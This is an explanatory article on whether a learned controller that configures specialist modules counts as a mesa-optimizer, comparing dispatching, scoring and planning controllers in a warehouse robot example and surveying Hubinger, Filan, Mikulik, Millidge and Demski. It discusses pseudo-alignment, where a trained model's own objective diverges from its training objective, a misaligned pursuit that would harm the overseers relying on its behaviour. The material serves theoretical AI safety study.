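# Does a learned controller that configures specialist modules count as a mesa-optimizer?

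## What a mesa-optimizer is, and what a configuring controller does

In AI safety research, mesa-optimization occurs when training a machine learning model, itself an optimization process, produces a model that runs its own optimization process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer, using the Greek *mesa* ("below") as the opposite of *meta*. They worried that the model's goal might differ from the goal of its training.

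In some trained systems, a learned component picks one specialist routine from a small set, fills in its inputs, runs it, and then picks the next. This component is a configuring controller, and the routines are its modules. The system can handle many different tasks by running the same few modules in different orders, which can look a lot like planning from the outside. Whether the system is a mesa-optimizer depends on how one defines an optimizer and on what the controller computes before it acts.

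### How training selects a model

To train a neural network, programmers write an objective function, which scores the model, and a learning algorithm, which changes the model's parameters to raise the score. They don't set each parameter themselves. The learning algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, moves every parameter a little in the better direction, and repeats.

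Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, meaning the mapping from what the model observes to what it does. Training then looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $O_{\text{base}}$ is the objective function and the expectation runs over the training situations. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and $O_{\text{base}}$ the base objective. For a warehouse robot, the base objective might be the number of parcels it delivers per hour.

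The parameters enter this formula only through the policy, so two models with quite different internal structures get the same score if they behave the same way in training. In practice, training often selects somewhat on internal structure as well, for example by penalizing large weights, but Hubinger and colleagues describe this selection as usually very coarse.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that score well on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that fits this definition.

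A mesa-optimizer therefore has to search, and the criterion for the search has to be present inside the system. A neural network meets both conditions if it predicts the results of several candidate plans and picks the plan whose predicted result it scores highest. An image classifier generally does not meet both, because it does not optimize anything itself, even though training optimized it to make few errors.

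For an idealized mesa-optimizer, one that always finds the best policy for its own objective, the authors write a second maximization that sits inside the first:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Training sets $\theta$, which determines $O_{\text{mesa}}$, the criterion the model uses to select its policy. The base optimizer scores the resulting policy, not $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly.

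The wording does not settle how many alternatives a system must consider before it is searching, or what makes a representation explicit (the paper's glossary has "internally-represented" instead). Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They expect it to be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, both for this reason and because researchers have limited means of looking inside neural networks.

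### Why behaviour does not settle it

Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, argued against defining an optimizer by its effects, although such a definition would be simpler. Under that definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. The water would probably evaporate or spill without the cap and stays put with it, so the cap meets the definition. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the optimizing was done by whoever designed it.

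One can exclude a bottle cap because it is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so Filan adds a second case, his liver. It is complicated and hard to describe, and given how the rest of his body works, he can hardly imagine it doing anything that would leave him with much more money in the bank. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

The test can also exclude systems that do optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan constructs optimizing systems that fail the test because the outcome would have been as good without them. He models them on Frankfurt cases in moral philosophy, which challenge the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

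Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap example to conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on which algorithm it runs. Hubinger later gave a further reason on AXRP, Filan's interview podcast: a model that searches and a model built out of heuristics can behave identically throughout training but differently afterwards. We therefore can't tell from a warehouse robot's delivery record, however good, whether the robot plans or relies on heuristics.

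The drawback of this approach is that someone has to specify which mechanisms count. Filan wanted a definition that one could check against an algorithm's source code without running the algorithm. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

A mesa-optimizer's own criterion, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, is its mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores in training. The two objectives may agree only in training, a situation that Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment.

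A system's behavioural objective is what it *appears* to pursue. More formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's observed behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, though some are trivial. A bottle cap's is "score 1 for doing what a bottle cap does, and 0 otherwise".

A system can have an informative behavioural objective without a mesa-objective. On AXRP, Hubinger hesitantly accepted a thermostat as an example, because it is so simple. His other candidate was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents clearly behave as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger said his guess was that they contain many heuristics and not much search, and so have no coherent mesa-objective.

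For the warehouse robot, the base objective is parcels per hour, and the behavioural objective might be "get the ordered parcel to the loading bay". The robot has a mesa-objective only if something inside it searches using a criterion.

### Modules as options

Formally, a configuring controller is a learned policy

$$c(s, g) = (m, x),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $g$ is a goal (some controllers do without one), $m$ is a module, and $x$ is that module's inputs. The module runs until it stops. The controller then runs again on the new state.

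Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, has had a standard vocabulary for this since Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their term for a module is an option, and an option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
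- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. A single action is also an option, lasting exactly one step. A higher-level "policy over options" selects an option, waits for it to end, and selects again.

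The 1999 framework leaves a module's inputs largely unspecified. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives each option an identifier, which can be an index, a goal or a point in a continuous space. "Drive to $x$" then becomes a family of options that share one network, and choosing $x$ is part of choosing the option. The paper also allows the upper policy to be a program that follows predefined rules. A hand-written program falls outside the dispute about mesa-optimizers because training did not produce it.

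This formalism does not specify how the upper policy chooses, so it would describe a policy that looks up its choice in the same way as one that runs an exhaustive search.

### A warehouse robot with three controllers

A warehouse robot might have four modules: drive to a place, open a door, pick up a parcel, and put it down. Driving can start anywhere. Opening requires a closed door in front of the robot, picking up requires a parcel within reach and an empty gripper, and putting down requires a parcel in the gripper. The robot is standing at a closed door with an empty gripper, and the parcel it has to collect is on a shelf in the next room. Three calls are enough to collect it: open the door, drive to the shelf, and pick up the parcel.

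If we ignore inputs, three calls allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences. The starting conditions rule out at least half of these, because neither picking up nor putting down can come first. Counting inputs adds sequences. With ten possible destinations, driving becomes ten different calls, so the robot has thirteen calls in all and the total rises from 64 to 13³ = 2,197.

*ASC* (2023) describes a real robot with pre-trained skills for navigating, picking and placing, and a learned policy that coordinates them. That policy can run navigation and picking at the same time, or stop navigating and start picking if the target object comes into view early. The warehouse robot is a simplified example of the same idea, and its controller could work in at least three ways.

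A **dispatching** controller maps the situation straight to a call. Training has left it with something like a table, in which one row pairs "closed door ahead, gripper empty, parcel beyond the door" with "open the door". Before acting, it finds the row that applies and reads off the module and the inputs. It doesn't evaluate alternative calls or predict what the world will be like afterwards. Once the door is open, a different row applies and the robot drives to the shelf. No part of the controller ever represents the whole sequence of three calls.

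According to Hubinger and colleagues, a controller that is literally a table, storing the right output for every input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Their claim does not automatically apply to a neural network that does the same job by recognizing similar situations, because such a network is not literally a table.

**Scoring.** A scoring controller gives each available module a number and runs the module with the highest. The obvious choice is what Sutton and colleagues call the option-value, $Q(s,o)$, which is the total reward expected from running option $o$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, here the best one, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that picking up the parcel earns a reward of 1, and that each extra call of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the robot opens the door now, it picks up the parcel on the third call, for a value of 0.9²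 = 0.81. If it first drives somewhere else, it has to drive back, which delays the pick-up to the fifth call and lowers the value to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the controller opens the door.

It does this without predicting anything. Sutton and colleagues point out that, given correct optimal option-values, choosing the highest one in each state yields the best policy available with those options, with no need for a model of what the options do. The consequences are already in the numbers, because training put them there. Each time an option ends, one standard learning rule makes the adjustment

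$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\big],$$

where $r$ is the (discounted) reward collected along the way, $k$ the number of time steps the option took, $s'$ the state in which it stopped, $\gamma$ the discount per time step and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. Over many runs, the reward for the parcel works its way back from the shelf to the door. When the robot is finally at work, all that remains of this in the present state is a 0.81 and a 0.66.

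The 2019 definition is hard to apply to this case. The controller considers alternatives, evaluates them and chooses based on the evaluation. But an image classifier typically also computes a score for every label and returns the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues use classifiers as an example of something that in general does not optimize.

**Planning.** A planning controller needs a model of each module and a goal that it can apply to predicted states. Sutton and colleagues define such a model, which predicts, for every state in which an option may start, where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. With these models, the controller can evaluate all 64 sequences before the robot moves. For each sequence, it predicts the state after the first call, uses that state to predict the one after the second, and does the same for the third. It then scores the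 final states against the goal and picks the best sequence. If sequences with the same beginning share their predictions, the controller needs at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions. The robot then opens the door, exactly as it did under the other two controllers.

Modules greatly reduce the compute this kind of calculation needs. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms, with the goal in one of the hallways. When they planned with single-cell moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per round, and after two rounds most cells still had none. With eight ready-made options for walking to a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

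However, that planning produced a set of stored values. A robot that plans overnight and only consults those values during the day is a scoring controller during the day. The three labels therefore describe what a controller computes when it chooses, regardless of how it got the numbers it uses.

Engineers could write the loop that runs through the 64 sequences and leave only the models and the scoring of states to training. Hubinger and colleagues call a similar case, a reinforcement learning system with a built-in tree search called TreeQN, an optimizer by design, and add that a sufficiently expressive network might learn a similar algorithm by itself. But elsewhere in the paper they still use "mesa-optimizer" for a system whose search is hard-coded and whose objective comes from training. Built-in search therefore probably does not disqualify a system on their usage, as long as training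 supplies the objective.

### The controller or the whole system

"Is it a mesa-optimizer?" can be a question about the controller alone or about the whole trained system, and the answers can differ. Suppose the robot has a dispatching controller and a driving module that compares possible routes across the warehouse and takes the shortest. This is a control-only architecture, meaning that the controller configures modules without comparing the predicted outcomes of plans, whatever the modules themselves do. The robot as a whole still searches every time it drives, although its controller does not.

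The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues favours asking whether the whole system is a mesa-optimizer, rather than the controller alone. They warn that the term refers to a neural network that implements an optimization process, not to a subsystem or subagent within it. However, they had a single network in mind. A modular robot may consist of several networks connected by ordinary code, with no obvious unit to which the term should apply.

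A system also doesn't have to search all the time to count as a mesa-optimizer. On AXRP, Filan said that he spends much of his day acting on instinct or carrying out earlier decisions, and asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger said that humans are mesa-optimizers because they clearly search and plan some of the time, though they aren't central examples. By that standard, a robot that searches only while driving might seem to qualify.

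The comparison is weaker than it looks because people often plan to choose what to do next, while the driving module chooses only a route to a destination the controller has already fixed. It ranks routes by length, regardless of which parcel is at the destination. The whole robot could be called a mesa-optimizer because of that search if training produced the route-finder or at least its criterion. The mesa-objective would then be short routes, which explains very little about which parcels the robot collects or where it leaves them.

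## The strict view: an optimizer must search over an explicit objective

Under the 2019 definition, a robot can deliver every parcel correctly without optimizing for anything. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, what training optimized it to do, from its goal, what the system itself optimizes for. A trained system always has a purpose, but it has a goal only if some process inside it compares candidates by a criterion.

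"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this view with evolution, which selected both plants and humans for reproductive fitness. According to the paper, plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, whereas human brains also run optimization algorithms, which is why people can do things as new as building computers. The paper offers this only as an analogy and says it probably won't survive close scrutiny.

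### Why require search

Hubinger's basic argument on AXRP is that a system selects strongly for a criterion when it searches through many possible plans and keeps the few that satisfy it. Its output will tend to satisfy that criterion, whatever it is. The criterion therefore acts as an objective, so it needs to be one that people like.

He also wanted a definition that would help predict the results of training. When several models would score equally well, the one that training produces depends on the inductive biases of the process. These are tendencies to favour some kinds of model, such as simple ones, over others. To work out whether these biases favour optimizers, we need to know how simple an optimizer's internal structure is. We can't estimate this if the definition is "anything that is well described as an optimizer", because that doesn't specify any internal structure.

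Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers know very little about networks' internals, so behaviour should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent works this way, but researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it searches or relies on heuristics.

Other researchers do find behavioural notions useful. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, for example, uses "motivations" as part of a model of an AI's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a motivation. That may be enough for forecasting, but it doesn't show whether the AI searches.

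A controller that doesn't meet the strict definition could still be dangerous. Hubinger said on AXRP that mesa-optimizers don't necessarily include every kind of model he and his co-authors are concerned about.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail. In the first two cases, it is still competently pursuing something. The researchers expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new situations, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective.

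Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, made this argument in a reply to Abram Demski, who had criticized the definition for excluding systems that steer without searching. The reply appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Mikulik argued that a selector given a very different input will still select an output that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work. He added that a controller, even one that in effect optimizes for something, seems more likely to stop working altogether.

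He had "fairly low confidence" in this. He thought it plausible that a system could behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without selecting anything. He also wrote that a purely behavioural distinction would be preferable, since behaviour ultimately causes the damage, but that he and his co-authors hadn't been able to find one. Demski mostly agreed and shared his low confidence.

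Mikulik also had a more practical reason. In reinforcement learning, every trained agent works as a controller, since it receives observations and has to act on them. If that were enough to make something an optimizer, it would be hard to talk about agents that aren't optimizers.

Tom Everitt, another alignment researcher, doubted that search makes behaviour more predictable. A planning agent may rely on a learned world model that works only in situations like those in training. In other situations, the agent still picks the plan with the best predicted result, but the predictions are wrong, so we can no longer use its objective to predict what it will bring about. An agent without search, however, may keep acting as if it wanted a high score as long as what it learned still applies.

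Mikulik conceded the point about world models but replied that it supports examining a system's internals. If we know that a system makes decisions using an internal evaluation of X, we can expect failures where that evaluation diverges from the rest of the system. Knowing only that the system looks as if it optimizes X doesn't tell us why that description has worked so far or when it will stop working.

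In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes the ultimate worry as optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and assumes that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. It calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. The definition may therefore leave out some dangerous systems that don't search, and include some that search but are too muddled to pursue a coherent objective.

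Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, later wrote that he was "happy to drop" the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their own goals generally differ from the reward they were trained on. So he regards search as a way of making the worry about their goals precise, rather than as essential to it.

### The dispatching and planning controllers

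Two of the three warehouse controllers are fairly easy to classify. The dispatching controller has no set of candidates and no criterion for comparing them, so it fails both parts of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task where simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a mesa-optimizer.

The same verdict seems to apply to a neural dispatcher, though it isn't literally a table. When Mikulik asked Hubinger about a policy that is a "bag of heuristics", Hubinger answered that he probably wouldn't count it unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process or something similar. A neural dispatcher therefore doesn't count either, provided it only recognizes situations. If its network contained a hidden search, it wouldn't be a dispatching controller.

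The planning controller meets the definition. The 64 sequences of calls are its search space, and its test on the predicted final states is its objective function.

An objective can be explicitly represented without being labelled as one. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program in which the variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path and "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, although the names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of the function labelled as utility. By the same reasoning, the planning controller's objective is whatever its loop and scoring together select for, regardless of which part its engineers named "goal".

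The goal might also come from outside. The warehouse's software could pass in an order, such as "parcel 12 to the loading bay", and engineers could write the test that checks a predicted state against it. Hubinger and colleagues say one advantage of built-in search is that it may let engineers specify the mesa-objective directly, so they seem willing to use the term even for a goal that people supply. But if people wrote both the search and the goal, training supplied only the predictions, and "optimizer by design" is a more informative description.

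### Four scores

The scoring controller is the hard case. Suppose the room with the parcel also has a side door, and the robot is standing at the main door with an empty gripper and has four calls available. The reward is still 1, and the factor is still 0.9 per extra call.

| Call | Robot picks up the parcel on | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door ahead | third call | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Drive to the side door | fourth call | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |
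| Drive to the charging point | fifth call | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| Drive to the loading bay, whose door shuts behind the robot | sixth call | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |

The controller computes the four numbers in the last column, finds that 0.81 is the highest, and opens the door. The middle column shows where the numbers come from, but the controller doesn't represent that information.

Read literally, the definition seems to cover this case. Hubinger and colleagues allow a search space to consist of "possible outputs", and the four calls are possible outputs. The scores exist inside the system, and the controller chooses the call with the highest score.

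Suppose a pallet blocks the far side of the door ahead, and the robot can see it through a window. A planning controller whose model of driving covers pallets predicts that opening this door won't help, and drives the robot to the side door instead. The scoring controller still gives the door ahead 0.81, unless its training has taught it to lower the score for a pallet. It picks the call that its scores rank highest, which is in a sense what Mikulik expects of a selector, but the ranking no longer reflects how soon the robot will get its parcel.

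The planning controller can fail in the same way, as Everitt's objection implies. If its model of driving doesn't cover pallets, it predicts a clear path and opens the same useless door. But it has less to learn, because it needs to know how pallets affect driving, which it can learn anywhere in the warehouse. The scoring controller needs the right score for this door with a pallet behind it and a parcel behind the pallet, so it must either have been trained on that combination or generalize to it correctly.

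### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge describes the general distinction behind this example in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization works out an answer for each new situation. His standard example is a program that builds a tree of possible moves from the current position and picks the best one. In amortized optimization, a system learns a function from situations to answers during training and then applies it. The term "amortized" comes from statistics. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

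For a planning controller that looks three calls ahead, direct optimization is

$$(a_1,a_2,a_3)^* = \arg\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3} U\big(\hat{s}(s,a_1,a_2,a_3)\big),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the predicted final state and $U$ scores it against the goal. The robot solves this problem afresh in every state $s$. Amortized optimization solves a different problem, once, during training:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

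Here $y_i$ is the answer or estimate that training provides for situation $s_i$, and $L$ measures how far the function's output $f_\phi(s_i)$ is from $y_i$. At work, the robot only evaluates $f_{\phi^*}(s)$.

Millidge classifies Q-learning methods, which produce scores like those in the table, as amortized. These methods use rewards only to update the learned function. He describes amortized agents as repeating and generalizing behaviour that led to reward in the past, without explicitly optimizing for reward when they act.

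Millidge expects the two kinds of system to behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which gives Mikulik's argument some support. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. A tree-searching chess program needs only the rules and a lot of compute, while an amortized one would have to train on millions of games. An amortized system's behavior in a new situation depends entirely on how well its learned function generalizes, and Millidge doubts that current neural networks generalize accurately very far from their training data.

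In the strict sense, a mesa-optimizer is roughly a direct optimizer that training produced. Millidge frames mesa-optimization as the question of whether amortized training will create direct optimizers inside the learned function, though he is fairly uncertain about this part of his essay. On this reading, the scoring controller is a mesa-optimizer only if the network that outputs 0.81 computes that score through its own internal search.

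The 2019 paper gives good evidence for the same reading. Hubinger and colleagues say that either the base optimizer or the learned algorithm can do the optimizing. They expect that penalizing a model for slow computation would push training to calculate heuristics in advance rather than leave the optimizing to a mesa-optimizer. The scores in the table are heuristics of this kind.

They also discuss DQN agents (deep Q-networks), which use a neural network to score every available action and normally take the one with the highest score. They write that a DQN agent that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search, "producing a mesa-optimizer". If picking the highest-scoring action were enough to make an agent a mesa-optimizer, this agent would have been one before it learned to search.

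### Whether a score is an objective

Mikulik was less sure than this passage suggests. In his exchange with Everitt, he questioned whether DQN agents are non-optimizers, because they perform a rudimentary optimization by taking the action with the highest score. If training went well, he said, the score function literally represents the agent's objective. He contrasted them with agents that learn a policy directly, whose networks are supposed to do well on an objective without representing it. He added that he was "quite confused" about the status of DQN agents and meant only that it was plausible to call them optimizers.

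If scoring controllers count as optimizers, any dispatching controller can be turned into an optimizer just by adding scores. The call in the matching row gets a score of 1, all other calls get 0, and the robot runs the call with the highest score. The robot behaves exactly as before, and it would be odd to say that it has become an optimizer. The new scores are almost as empty as the bottle cap's behavioural objective. Image classifiers also pick the highest of several numbers, so that step alone doesn't make something an optimizer.

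Mikulik could answer that his scores are meaningful because training made them accurate predictions of reward. But then the classification depends on how a network acquired its scores, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs. Under their definition, two networks that compute the same four scores in the same way should get the same classification, even if only one learned them by predicting reward.

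Getting an objective out of the scores also takes some work, because each score combines how good an outcome is and how far off it is into one number. A score of 0.81 could mean a parcel worth 1 that the robot picks up on the third call, one worth 0.9 on the second, or one worth 0.81 on the first.

Someone who knows where each call leads can separate them again. Once the learning rule from the previous section has settled, and if we count each call as one time step with predictable results, the reward for a call is

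$$r = Q(s,o) - 0.9\,\max_{o'} Q(s',o').$$

After the robot has opened the door, it needs two more calls, so the best score in the new state is 0.9. The reward for opening the door is therefore 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. For the pick-up, which ends the task, it is 1 − 0 = 1. The scores therefore contain the information that training rewarded picking up parcels and not opening doors. However, the calculation requires knowing which state $s'$ follows each call, and the scoring controller has no model to predict this, so its objective is at best implicit in its scores.

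The boundary between direct and amortized optimization isn't sharp, though. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends Millidge's essay, suggests treating the two as ends of a spectrum. Suppose the robot predicts just one call ahead and uses learned scores from there. It predicts that the door will be open, looks up the best score in that state, 0.9, and multiplies it by 0.9 for the extra call. The result is 0.81 again, but this time the robot has predicted an outcome and evaluated it. Millidge points out that most modern planning systems, including AlphaGo, mix the two approaches in a similar way.

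The one-call version arguably qualifies, because it compares the predicted results of its options. The pure scoring controller doesn't compare results, so it is better classed as a non-optimizer under the 2019 definition, although the wording alone doesn't rule out counting it as an optimizer. Mikulik suggested comparing how coherent the preferences of DQN agents look with those of agents trained by PPO, a common method for learning a policy directly. If agents that score actions, as DQN agents do, were much more coherent in new situations, that would be a practical reason to group them with the planners.

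### When only a module searches

If the robot's dispatching controller and the route-finding driving module it calls were parts of a single trained network, that network would be a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, whatever the controller did.

That is hard to reconcile with the claim in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective determines its behavioural objective. Suppose two robots have identical route planners, but their destination tables send one to the loading bay with its parcels and the other to the rubbish skip. Both have the same mesa-objective, short routes. An observer would infer different behavioural objectives, so the claim is false for these robots. It makes sense only for systems in which the search decides most of what the system does.

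One could try to save the claim by including the destination in the objective. On one drive the robot would optimize for reaching the shelf quickly, and on the next for reaching the bay quickly. On AXRP, Hubinger said something similar about people. Filan asked whether someone who plans to play Go, and then plans moves within the game, is a mesa-*mesa*-optimizer. Hubinger guessed not, because the person probably uses the same machinery for both, and so is one optimizer that optimizes for different things at different times.

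But in Hubinger's example, the decision to play Go came from the same machinery that finds the moves. The robot's destination came from a table. Each drive has an objective, but no search compared one destination with another. Hubinger's remark about heuristics that guide a planning process doesn't clearly help either. AlphaGo's learned heuristics steer the search towards promising moves, but the search still determines which move is played, whereas the robot's table determines the destination and the search only finds a route to it.

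The route planner and the table respond differently to unfamiliar situations. If someone blocks an aisle, the planner finds another route, even one no robot has driven before. But if the parcel is inside a locked cabinet and the table has no row for cabinets, the robot may stand still or apply the row for shelves. The argument from coherent behaviour therefore applies to how the robot drives, but not to which parcels it collects or what it does with them.

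A small change to the controller would alter this. Suppose that three shelves hold the same item, and the controller gets the distance to each from the route planner before choosing a destination. The distances are 40, 25 and 60 metres, so it sends the robot to the second shelf. The controller has chosen its next module call by comparing predicted outcomes, so for this decision the robot has a planning controller, even if the comparison takes only a line of code.

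If the driving module uses a standard shortest-path algorithm that engineers installed, it does not give the robot a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into a system might make learned search less likely, because it leaves less optimization for training to add.

The controller's lack of search matters less when the modules do more of the task. A route-finding module has very little influence on where parcels end up. But if a learned module accepts "fulfil this order" and plans the entire delivery, it determines nearly all of the outcome, and the controller may only switch it on. The architecture would still be control-only, but the robot would be a mesa-optimizer in every way that worried Hubinger and colleagues, and its mesa-objective would be in the module.

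## Broader views: steering toward a goal, or representing one, is enough

Abram Demski, who came up with Filan's bottle cap example, agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps. But in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to "Risks from Learned Optimization", he objects that the 2019 definition, by requiring search, also excludes much more capable things, such as plants. Two years later he discussed wider definitions. Under one, a trained model counts as a mesa-optimizer if it steers effectively toward an objective, and under another it counts if it represents an objective explicitly. Neither requires search, so a dispatching controller might qualify.

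### Selection and control

Demski thinks people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. One is a selection process, which can try options and compare them. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that builds a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, measures how good it is, tries another, and eventually returns one. Trying a bad candidate only wastes time, because it doesn't make the others worse and only the final output matters.

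A control process has to act in the world, and it gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which converts sensor readings into movements and follows only one path. Each turn affects the outcome and changes what the missile can do next.

This makes control harder to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, measured optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. The planning controller's loop defines such a space. It goes through 64 sequences of calls, and if only one collects the parcel, the target is 1 in 64. The dispatching controller makes the same three calls, but it contains no list of alternatives. An observer might count 64 sequences, or 2,197 if the ten possible destinations count separately, and nothing in the controller determines which count is right. Demski calls this situation "very subjective". The observer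 has to supply the alternatives, the baseline and often the objective.

Some later writing treats this subjectivity as part of the concept. The LessWrong entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes optimization as a way people view a process when assuming it has a target makes the outcome easy to predict. The entry then describes optimization processes as searching for actions and plans, so it doesn't clearly cover controllers that don't search. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) treats goal-directedness similarly, emphasizing how well a formal model fits the system it models.

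Demski's other examples lie between the bottle cap and a full planner. A thermostat senses that a room is too cold and turns on the heating. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a similar device could use many sensors and many kinds of correction, with no single part representing the target. He says plants are like very complex thermostats of this kind.

A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target. If it calculates its course from a formula, it isn't searching, so it has no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it represents an objective and works out how to achieve it. Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way.

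A chess program playing a game is a controller, since every move matters. But it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities, so it's a control process with a selection process inside, which is enough to meet the 2019 definition. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before this stage.

The planning controller has the same structure as the chess program. We can judge it as a selector, by whether it finds the best plan according to its model, or as a controller, by whether the parcel arrives. A robot whose model doesn't cover pallets can be a perfect selector but fail as a controller when it opens a door blocked by a pallet. Demski compares confusing the two to confusing a map with the territory.

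A search can also contain a control problem, because a good search algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses computing time.

Demski tried several ways of making the distinction precise and found a problem with each. One was to treat selection as offline computation, where only the end result matters, and control as online computation, where every step matters. Evolution doesn't fit this well, because it is clearly a selection process on his account but looks more like an online one. He eventually suggested that "selection" and "control" may describe two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

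*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) offers a cleaner version, based on where the options are. Suppose you want the heaviest rock in a pile that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. You can compare the rocks on a balance one by one, or you can weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search this "map" of the pile. The same algorithm works in both cases. The spreadsheet takes more work and adds sources of error, but you can make it before you know the task and reuse it for other tasks. A warehouse robot that gets a different order every few minutes could benefit from a map for the same reason.

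### Mesa-controllers

In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), he argued that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to help it achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any trained model with a strategy that effectively steers toward an objective. Mesa-controllers include mesa-searchers, models that work like thermostats, and models that have memorized effective interventions.

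One of his reasons is that "search" is very ambiguous. He describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables, and the warehouse robot could use a method from any point on it.

| Demski's continuum | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search | Predict the result of all 64 sequences |
| Heuristic search | Predict only the sequences that start with a promising call |
| Iteration that exploits the problem's structure, such as binary search | Find a shelf by repeatedly halving the range of shelf numbers |
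| Direct calculation, such as calculus | Compute the best place to wait from a formula |
| Light computation, such as a decision tree | Check whether the door is closed, then whether the gripper is empty, and so on |
| Lookup table | Find the row for this exact situation |

Demski sees no need to decide where search ends, because he would include all the cases. Drawing that line would be awkward for the scoring controller, which compares every available call, like brute-force search, but uses scores already calculated during training, like a lookup table.

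His main argument is that if a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because it doesn't matter which algorithm causes the damage. If models that don't search turn out to be less dangerous, he considers them an easier case to guard against, but still part of the problem.

The first part of Demski's argument is hard to dispute if "equally effective" covers every situation the two models will ever face, but researchers can check only some of them. A dispatching controller and a planning controller may deliver the same number of parcels in training, but if Mikulik is right that controllers are more likely to break down on unfamiliar inputs, they won't be equally effective afterwards. Demski's argument is therefore a good reason to worry about any dispatcher that does stay competent, but it doesn't establish how many will.

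Demski thinks people tend to worry less about mesa-controllers because it is hard to see how a badly misaligned one would arise. A network seems to have no reason to memorize effective strategies for an objective it wasn't trained on. He answers that realistic networks compress their strategies rather than storing literal tables, and a simple strategy can fit all the training examples and still generalize in the wrong direction.

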